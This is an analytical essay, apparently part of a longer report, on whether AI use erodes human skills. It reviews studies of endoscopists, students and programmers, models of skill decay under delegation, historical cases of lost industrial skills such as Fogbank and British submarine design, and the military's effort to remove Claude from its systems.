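The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

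The sample was small, and the researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Still, the results suggest that practicing one part of a job doesn't preserve skill at the other parts, and that supervising a machine attentively may maintain some of the skill it replaces.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using ENDO-AID, a system that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen, at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others.

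The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

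This result is worrying because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But the study was observational, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record, and the doctors were busier. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

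Detection was also low with the system switched on. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it in the first. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same system raised detection by about a fifth, so if the doctors and patients had stayed the same, we would expect a rate of about 34 per cent with AI. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the system could not make up the difference, or adenomas were rarer or harder to find in the second period for some other reason. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

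Disuse also seems an unlikely cause. The doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so they had plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the system become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, said the result surprised him and attributed it partly to over-reliance, according to Fortune (2025). If he is right, the Polish doctors were more like the commander without sentries than like Awadh's army, and they might recover quickly if they stopped expecting help.

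### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform after an AI tool is taken away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used a system called GI Genius, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

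| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

A null result is informative only to the extent that the study could have detected a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, though the two studies counted different things. It still allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which would matter to patients. The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker, partly because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group's last-phase colonoscopies also came about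 17 months after its first-phase ones on average, and the ordinary experience gained in between could hide some loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the skill loss may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI held steady after the tool was introduced.

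Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked for never-skilling, but doctors who trained with AI did better on later quality measures than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That is weak support for the common claim that AI is already eroding doctors' skills, but so few people have looked that the lack of other evidence is only a weak reason to reject the claim.

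### School mathematics

The evidence on learners is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign them to use AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school. About fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

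Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Everyone then took an exam without any help.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well, so the tutor avoided the harm without teaching them noticeably more. Teachers who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both versions were a great success, and the GPT Base pupils themselves didn't think they had learned less.

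The trial covered one school, and pupils took each exam in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows whether the gap would have widened or closed by the end of the year. GPT-4 also made many mistakes on these problems, while the tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions. Some of the difference between the two versions may therefore come from the tutor's accuracy rather than its hints.

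### Ten minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on 1,222 people. In the first, Americans recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the control group, and skipped more of them.

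Part of that gap was an artefact. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those who passed the threshold with the AI's help. This excluded 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 AI users. In the second experiment, with 667 people, they fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

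In the second experiment, 61 per cent of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the controls. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

Adults don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. The control group was warmed up from doing a dozen problems, while many of the AI users had not done any. They also had no reason to try hard, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. The experiments show that people who skip practice miss its benefits and may give up sooner, which is how never-skilling would begin, but they don't show that anyone lost a skill.

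### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open on their screens.

Everyone then took a test alone. The control group averaged 56.3 per cent, and the AI group averaged 7.2 percentage points more. A week later, the control group averaged 50 per cent and the AI group's lead was 3.9 points. In the second week, the AI group also wrote better essays without help.

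About 61 per cent of the AI users worked with the chatbot, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9 per cent mainly had it do the work. Those who delegated handed in better essays in the first week but had no advantage when they wrote alone in the second. This comparison is only suggestive, since the students again chose how to use AI.

Several things probably explain why these students gained and the Turkish pupils did not. The undergraduates with AI studied for as long, on average, as those without it. They also knew that they would be tested and that their results would affect their pay. The subject probably mattered too. A clear explanation of gene editing teaches much of what a student needs for a test on it, but people learn to solve equations mostly by practising.

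### Learning to program

AI already does more of the work in programming than in any other occupation, and studies of skill loss there have had mixed results. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had used OpenAI's Codex, an early code generator, did as well without it as beginners who had not used it. A week later they were slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

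In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the half with the assistant scored clearly lower.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17 per cent difference. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

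Shen and Tamkin think errors explain much of the difference. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, while a typical AI user ran into one. Among the AI users, the subgroups that had the assistant write or repair everything averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. The subgroups that asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. But each subgroup had between two and seven people.

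Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, though The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the group mostly junior. The result is therefore about people of any age learning something new. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the whole experiment took about an hour, so it measured how much people had learned, not how well they kept it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because anyone can look up the syntax. They were treating that skill as harmless to hand to AI, which seems fair.

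The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. The company had no obvious interest in this finding, which should make readers trust it slightly more.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to current practice by testing a coding agent, an AI system that edits files itself. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent running GPT-4.1, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

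The agent's users produced better pages in less time but understood their own code much less well. When everyone then had to extend the code without the agent, its users did only slightly better. After the researchers adjusted for the better code that group had started with, the group did worse, though its members still preferred the agent.

Nobody in this experiment worked without AI, and people naturally remember less about code they didn't write. The experiment therefore shows poor understanding of one program, not a general loss of skill. But poor understanding of a program is a problem for anyone who has to check an AI's work on it.

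Evidence from longer periods is weaker because researchers did not assign who used AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite contests. Elite programmers may have used AI to practise more and others to practise less. Or people who had already lost interest may have both improved more slowly and turned to AI.

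Together, the trials suggest that AI harms learning when it does the part of the work people learn from. The amount of AI use seems to matter less.

### From persons to organisations

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its staff do. If a firm's senior programmers keep their skills but the firm trains nobody to replace them, it loses those skills as they retire.

Some evidence suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way. AI may explain only part of the decline, because interest rates had also risen and technology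 firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to account for these other causes by comparing workers within the same firm.

Training may also suffer for the beginners who do get hired. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey of American medical trainees in which 85.5 per cent used AI tools and 97.1 per cent had received no formal instruction in using them. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, a programme in which newcomers work on open-source software under a mentor, and that mentors now matter more.

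Experience may protect people too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and others of an AI drafting assistant for patent lawyers. After using it, senior lawyers wrote better on their own, but junior lawyers did not. If this holds in other fields, AI would widen the skill gap between people who learned their trade before it and those who learned after.

Organisations may also find it harder to notice that their staff are losing skills. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, stronger programmers did better with the chatbot, but nearly everyone scored highly with the agent. Managers who judge staff by their output would therefore no longer see who understands the work. Awadh had a similar problem, since nobody inspected the troops that the revenue collectors claimed to employ.

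The debugging gap found by Shen and Tamkin is worrying because managers often assume that people will check what AI produces. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a manager's span of control, the number of people one manager can supervise well. They call it crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can reliably oversee without tiring or making too many errors, but they offer no data.

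STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video for each paper submitted to its 2027 meeting, in which an author explains the result. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says it requires the video because researchers can now use AI to write a paper on an important problem that they don't understand themselves. Authors may still use AI. The video is a weak test of understanding, since a determined author could rehearse an explanation without following the proof, but reading the paper alone doesn't test the author's understanding at all.

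### How long the losses last

Researchers know least about duration, which matters most for reversibility. In most of these studies, people took the unaided test almost immediately:

| Setting | AI system | Unaided result compared with no AI | Time between losing AI and the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, Poland | ENDO-AID | Worse | None, as doctors still used it on other days |
| Colonoscopy, Norway | GI Genius | No clear change | Several months |
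| School mathematics | GPT-4 | Worse with GPT Base, about the same with GPT Tutor | Same session |
| Fractions | GPT-5 | Worse | Minutes |
| Essay on a new topic | GPT-4o | Better | One week |
| New programming library | GPT-4o | Worse | Minutes |

None of these studies followed people through years of daily AI use, and the nawab's army took years to decay. A loss of skill seen in a ten-minute experiment might vanish by the next morning or grow with each working day, and these experiments can't show which.

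The AI systems in these trials are also out of date. In most of the trials, people asked a chatbot for help, while programmers in 2026 can hand over tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to damage learning more than the assistant they tested, because users have even less to do. But better systems might make more skills safe to lose.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. The datasets that record how millions of people use AI don't measure what those people learn, and the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

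No study has taken AI away from a whole organisation for months to see whether its staff could manage. The closest evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents during unplanned outages of their AI tool. Agents who had been using the tool still handled chats faster than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. But the outages were short, and the agents had always conducted the chats themselves.

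## Whether lost skills can be recovered

The trials of AI assistance were too short to show whether people who lose a skill can get it back. Two papers from 2026 model the question mathematically, and in both models people can end up delegating everything and continue to do so. The evidence on relearning and on organisations that lost a skill is more encouraging.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

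Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and gives the rest to an AI system. Write *s* for the person's skill and *a* for the AI's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* for the share of tasks the person delegates. Skill grows with practice and fades with delegation:

> change in *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ds*]

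Inside the square brackets, (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) is the learning term, which is largest when the person does most tasks alone and still has much to learn. Δ*ds* is the decay term, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and the person's skill, and Δ sets its strength. The factor in front slows all change as skill nears 0 or 1, so skill stays between them.

Delegation follows results:

> change in *d* = κ*d*(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

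The squared terms measure how far the person's work and the AI's work fall short of perfect. People delegate more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse, and κ sets how fast they adjust.

Suppose first that someone permanently delegates half their tasks, and that Δ is 2. The expression in square brackets in the skill equation becomes 0.5(1 − *s*) − *s*, which is zero when *s* is one third. Skill rises below that level and falls above it, so it ends at one third wherever it started. Someone who always delegates a fifth of the work ends at two thirds, and someone who never delegates ends at full skill.

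Now let people adjust, and give the AI a skill of 0.5. Delegation holds still only when the person is exactly as good as the AI. At that level, skill holds still when (1 − *d*) × 0.5 = 2 × *d* × 0.5, which makes *d* one third. Almost any small departure from this balance point grows, though. Take two people with a skill of 0.5:

- Ann delegates 30 per cent of her tasks. She practises enough to improve, begins to beat the AI, and so delegates less. She ends up doing everything herself at full skill.
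- Ben delegates 40 per cent. He slips below the AI, delegates more and practises less, until he has no skill and delegates everything. Had he kept delegation at 40 per cent, his skill would have settled at 0.43.

A curve separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. People who start with more skill can safely delegate more, so beginners are the most at risk.

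Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI enlarges the range of starting points that end in low skill. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of one ninth. Since the dividing curve rises with skill, someone at 0.5 can now safely delegate at most one ninth, and Ann ends up with low skill, as Ben does. The theorem holds because, in this model, a better AI never makes anyone delegate less, and delegating more never leaves anyone more skilled. So anyone who would lose their skill with the weaker AI would also lose it with the better one.

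The loss also takes longer to show when the AI is better. Delegating to an AI that is better than you improves your results at first, but this advantage ends, at the latest, when you would have overtaken the AI through practice alone. Someone who starts at a skill of 0.4 would overtake an AI of 0.5 after about 0.7 units of the model's time, and an AI of 0.8 after about 5.1 units.

None of this makes the loss irreversible. If *d* is zero, the skill equation has only its learning term, so any skill above zero climbs back to full. Ben stays where he is because the AI does better than he does today, and Huang and Vishnoi assume that people consider only present performance.

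The size of the danger depends heavily on Δ, which nobody has measured. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate it, but they use invented data. If Δ were 0.2 instead of 2, the balance point with the weaker AI would be a delegation of five sixths, and Ben would be safe.

### The threshold at 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses similar equations and reaches a more alarming conclusion. Its model also assumes that people delegate more when those around them do. The paper simulates 100 people for 200 time steps, each starting with a skill of about 0.8 and about a tenth of their work delegated. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's capability was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when the capability was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. The paper puts the critical threshold near 0.85, where skill falls most steeply.

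To place real systems on this scale, they divided AI scores on four tests, covering knowledge, programming, medicine and law, by the scores of human experts. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later. The systems of late 2026 would presumably reach 1, where the equations no longer have a stable state in which people keep their skills.

The threshold appears only when the simulation adds random variation, which pushes some people across the dividing line. In the equations alone, the high-skill state stays stable for any AI capability below 1. The threshold's position probably also depends on the starting skill of 0.8, since people in the model have a reason to delegate once the AI is more capable than they are.

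Park and colleagues also claim that the loss is close to permanent, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. But with their own settings, regaining half of a lost skill takes less time than losing it did. People in their model learn in proportion to the skill they already have, plus a small constant, so someone who has lost everything starts very slowly. Without AI, skill grows by 0.05 × (*s* + 0.01)(1 − *s*) per step, which takes it from zero to one half in about 92 steps. Under full delegation, skill takes about 154 steps to fall from 1 to 0.01.

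The paper gives about 2,000 steps for this recovery in one place and at most 78 in another. The larger figure can't be right, because recovery to one half would take only 1,000 steps even if learning never sped up after the first step.

In both models, people who stop delegating recover their skills. But delegation persists because the AI continues to do better than people who have stopped practising.

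### Where the decay rates come from

Park and colleagues took their decay rates from published studies, using one observation for each field. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell by 21 per cent in 12 weeks, which gives a decay of about 2 per cent a week. But any curve with one adjustable number can pass through one point, so the fit isn't evidence that skills decay along this curve. Over a year, the same formula would leave the doctors with 36 per cent of their original detection rate, finding adenomas in about one patient in ten, and nobody has reported a fall close to that large.

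The figure for education is also flawed because the model treats the Turkish pupils' lower exam scores as forgetting, when the pupils had mostly learned less in the first place.

A failure rate does not show how much skill has been lost. Park and colleagues report that 38 per cent of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness, and conclude that average skill had fallen by about 38 per cent. But if pilots' scores were spread evenly between 70 and 90, the pass mark was 70, and everyone lost 8 points, 40 per cent would fail even though the average had dropped by only a tenth. The simulator study behind the figure also had no earlier scores for comparison, so it could not measure a loss.

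In their largest test, they fitted the model to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. With three parameters, the model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation, and it scores better than models with 16 and 30 parameters on a standard measure that penalises extra ones.

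But adopting the internet isn't the same as having a machine do one's mathematics, and many other things in schools and societies changed over the same two decades. The timing also weakens the case. The average score in OECD countries fell from 500 to 489 in the fifteen years to 2018, then to 472 by 2022, so 17 of the 28 points were lost in the period when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues answer that the decline began before the pandemic, but only 11 points had been lost by 2018.

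They acknowledge that the school data can't establish a cause, and they say readers should treat the threshold as a hypothesis until long studies test it. That seems right, but their firmer language about irreversible collapse goes well beyond that position.

### Relearning

Neither model accounts for past skill, so someone who falls from a skill of 0.9 to 0.3 improves at exactly the same rate as a beginner who has just reached 0.3. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that past skill does affect how fast people improve.

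In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and timed how long he needed to learn them again. Relearning a list took him roughly 34 per cent less time after one day, and still about a fifth less after a month. He tested only himself, but Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros repeated the experiment in 2015, again with one person, and found that the time saved declined along a similar curve.

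Nonsense syllables are hard to remember because they mean nothing, and Ebbinghaus studied them only briefly. In a 1984 study, Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to fifty years earlier. They had forgotten a good deal in the first few years, but most of what remained lasted for decades. In a 1962 study, Edwin Fleishman and James Parker trained people on a tracking task similar to flying an aircraft. After up to two years without practice, the subjects had lost little of the skill, and they regained it in the first twenty minutes of retraining.

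Some skills fade faster than others. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose mental skills through disuse more than physical ones, which fits the pilots who could still fly by hand but had trouble keeping track of their position. Still, a radiologist with twenty years of experience who has read scans with AI for the last five could probably regain her old standard in weeks or months, and she would still be far ahead of a new student.

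Her younger colleague learned the job with AI and never read scans well alone, so he has nothing to relearn. He needs the full training from people who can still do the work. The evidence on relearning is therefore encouraging about deskilling but not about never-skilling.

Experienced radiologists can relearn lost skills quickly, but a hospital loses this advantage when they retire. It could pass the exit test in its fifth year with AI and fail it in its twenty-fifth.

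### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed to make Fogbank again. It had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and the production plant had closed in the 1990s, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Only a small pilot plant was left.

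The NNSA saw the danger from the start. It planned to build a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would practise in the pilot plant. It also considered a substitute material, but dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. One of its own earlier reviews had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

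The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first manufacturing facility built on the site in thirty years, so people had also lost practice at building one. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The pilot plant ran out of money in 2003, when the NNSA moved funds to more urgent programmes, and it did less work than planned after that. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches.

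The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late and eight years after the programme began. The overrun came to $69 million:

| What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixing the Fogbank process | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute after all | $23 million |
| Keeping the idle warhead assembly plant ready | $24 million |

These sums leave out the planned cost of the new plant. Part of the last sum went to keeping the assembly technicians in practice, so that the NNSA wouldn't lose a second skill while recovering the first.

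The NNSA disputes that it ever forgot the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the decision to close the plant and said that retirements had made rebuilding harder. An agency asking Congress for money had reason to deny losing a nuclear secret, but the distinction between forgetting a recipe and losing the ability to use it has some merit. The NNSA no longer had the equipment or most of the people.

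The recipe also turned out to be incomplete. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the modern version left out an impurity that the warhead needed, so they had to change the process to put it back. The original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered. Had production continued, nobody would have needed to know, because the workers would have kept making Fogbank the old way.

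### Britain's submarine designers

Britain did most of the design work for its Vanguard submarines in the 1980s and signed the contract for its next class, the Astute, in 1997. In between, the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness shed most of its workforce, and the Ministry of Defence passed much of its responsibility to private companies. *Learning from Experience*, a study by Schank, Lacroix and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, found that both the ministry and the companies had greatly underestimated the effects of the gap between designs and the transfer of responsibility.

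By November 2009, the Astute submarine programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget, according to official figures. The original price had been optimistic and the designers were using new software, but the help they needed suggests that lost skill was also an important cause. From 2003, engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, helped the British finish the design. The first submarine entered service in 2010.

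To avoid a repeat, Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in RAND's *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, advised Britain to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen through periods of low demand and to work with other countries. RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* found that, for the American shipyards, keeping surplus designers through a gap in work was cheaper than letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it later.

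Whether it is worth keeping unused skills depends on how long they will go unused. Suppose that a shipyard can keep 500 surplus designers for £50 million a year, and that losing them would cost £300 million in retraining and delays. Keeping them is cheaper if the yard will need them again within six years. People who delegate a skill to AI usually expect never to need it again, so by this calculation they have no reason to maintain it.

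Both organisations recovered their skills, but they had advantages that Awadh lacked. The US Navy still had its old W76 warheads and the Royal Navy its older submarines, so neither country was undefended while it relearned. Awadh's nawab would have had to rebuild his army with the Company's troops already in the country. Britain could also borrow people from Electric Boat in the United States, which had never stopped designing submarines, much as Egypt recruited canal pilots from abroad in 1956. If every hospital in the world adopts similar AI systems within a few years, their staff may lose the same skills at about the same time, leaving no hospital with skilled people to lend to the others.

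The comparison with AI is imperfect because an organisation that delegates to AI keeps getting the product, so it has less reason to check whether its staff still have the skill. Nobody was making Fogbank or designing British submarines during the gap, so each government noticed the loss as soon as it wanted the product.

### Can AI teach the skills it replaced?

An optimist could answer that the best way to relearn a skill is from the AI system itself, which can do the work, stays available after human experts retire, and can explain each step to any number of people at once. Such a source would have helped the NNSA in 2000.

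The board game Go provides good evidence that this can work. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After AI systems began to beat the best humans in 2016, the players made better decisions and tried more new moves. They studied the AI's games and then played better without it. The American undergraduates who used a chatbot to learn about a new topic also did better alone a week later.

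Huang and Vishnoi added this kind of learning to their model by letting people who delegate pick up some skill from the AI's work, with a strength β. Someone who delegates everything then ends with a skill of β*a*/(β + Δ) instead of zero, where *a* is the AI's skill and Δ is the strength of forgetting. If β and Δ are both 2 and *a* is 0.8, the person ends with a skill of 0.4. A better AI now raises this minimum, which softens the theorem that better AI is worse for people's skills. But for people to end with 90 per cent of the AI's skill, learning from its work would have to be nine times as strong as forgetting.

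This may be too pessimistic about teaching, since a good tutor makes people do the work themselves. The version of GPT-4 that gave hints did not harm Turkish pupils' learning as the ordinary version did. In the model's terms, a pupil who solves a problem with a hint is mostly practising.

The plan needs an AI system that works and that people can trust. A hospital that leaves its supplier because the price has gone up can still find one, since its staff can learn from a rival system or a freely downloadable one. It is less likely to find one if it leaves because the AI has been making mistakes or because somebody has tampered with it. A misleading tutor can do harm, as the experiment on medical students showed.

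Even a teacher people don't trust can be useful if they can check its answers. A programmer can run the code, and a radiologist can compare her reading with the biopsy. Fogbank was harder to check, because the only real test of a warhead is an explosion. An AI that had learned the process from the NNSA's old records would also have missed the impurity, though it might have found the cause faster once the batches failed.

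An AI tutor could help people recover a lost skill, but they also need a reason to practise, which is harder to provide. Professional Go players have one because tournaments forbid help from AI and pay the winners. Most employers pay for the result, however the employee gets it. Their employees would leave the tutor unused while another AI did the work, and would turn to it only after losing access to that AI, when they already needed the skill.

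Institutions can give people an earlier reason to delegate less. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a shortfall of 0.04. If people add 0.21 to that for the practice they lose with each delegated task, the total is 0.25, and they delegate as if the AI's skill were only 0.5. That would put Ann back on the safe side.

Park and colleagues simulated compulsory practice with an AI of 0.90. When people had to do a fifth of the work unaided, such as one day a week, their average skill ended at 0.31 instead of 0.16. They call this a 92 per cent improvement, but people still ended with well under half the skill they started with, and getting above one half took two days of unaided work in five. The exact figures deserve little weight, given the decay rates used to produce them. In Fleishman and Parker's experiment, twenty minutes of practice restored tracking skills, so much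 less practice might be enough for people who once knew the work well.

Airlines already spend money to maintain their pilots' flying skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised them to have pilots fly by hand more often, and pilots must regularly pass simulator tests to keep their licences. Passengers ultimately pay for that practice, and every airline has to follow the same rules. A hospital that asked its radiologists to read a fifth of their scans without AI would have to bear the cost itself, while other hospitals would not.

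## Infrastructure, interested groups and debt around AI

A hospital could be unable to give up its AI system even if its radiologists kept all their skills. It might have rebuilt the whole department around the software, people who gain from the system might block its removal, or the hospital might have borrowed money that it can repay only from what the AI saves.

### Whose capital is sunk

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items.

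This capital belongs to the AI firms, so a hospital that stops using AI loses none of it. By the logic of Vernon's obsolescing bargain, the spending should weaken the firms' bargaining position, because they can't move a data centre out of a country that raises its taxes, and they need customers to recover what they have spent. But the spending also gives them a strong reason to fight any law that would reduce the use of AI.

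Customers make their own investments when they write programs that call an AI system, adopt procedures that depend on it, and cut the staff who used to do the work. Like Hawaii's sugar mills, these investments lose much of their value when the supply stops.

How much a customer would lose depends on whether it is leaving one supplier or leaving AI. Suppose a hospital pays 1 million a year for a system that reads its scans, and radiologists would cost 7 million a year for the same work. Switching to an equally priced rival would cost a one-off 2 million for new connections, testing and training. Over five years, the present supplier could raise its price to almost 1.4 million a year before the hospital would save money by switching. With no rival, it could charge almost 7 million a year. Competition limits what the supplier can charge, but going back to radiologists would still cost the hospital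 an extra 6 million a year.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

The US defence department has made the best-documented attempt to leave an AI supplier. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the security hurdles for the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026 its model, Claude, was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. Claude's uses included analysing intelligence inside Maven, an intelligence and targeting system made by the contractor Palantir.

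Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in early March 2026. The military got six months to remove Claude, which Fortune (2026) describes as already widely embedded in its systems.

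A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The slow part was rebuilding what people had put around it. Air Force Times, carrying a Reuters report, lists what users and contractors expected to lose:

- Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because its staff had used Anthropic's coding tool to make many of its prompts and workflows.
- Developers would lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data.
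- Some staff were already back to searching datasets by hand in Excel.
- The head of one contractor thought that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

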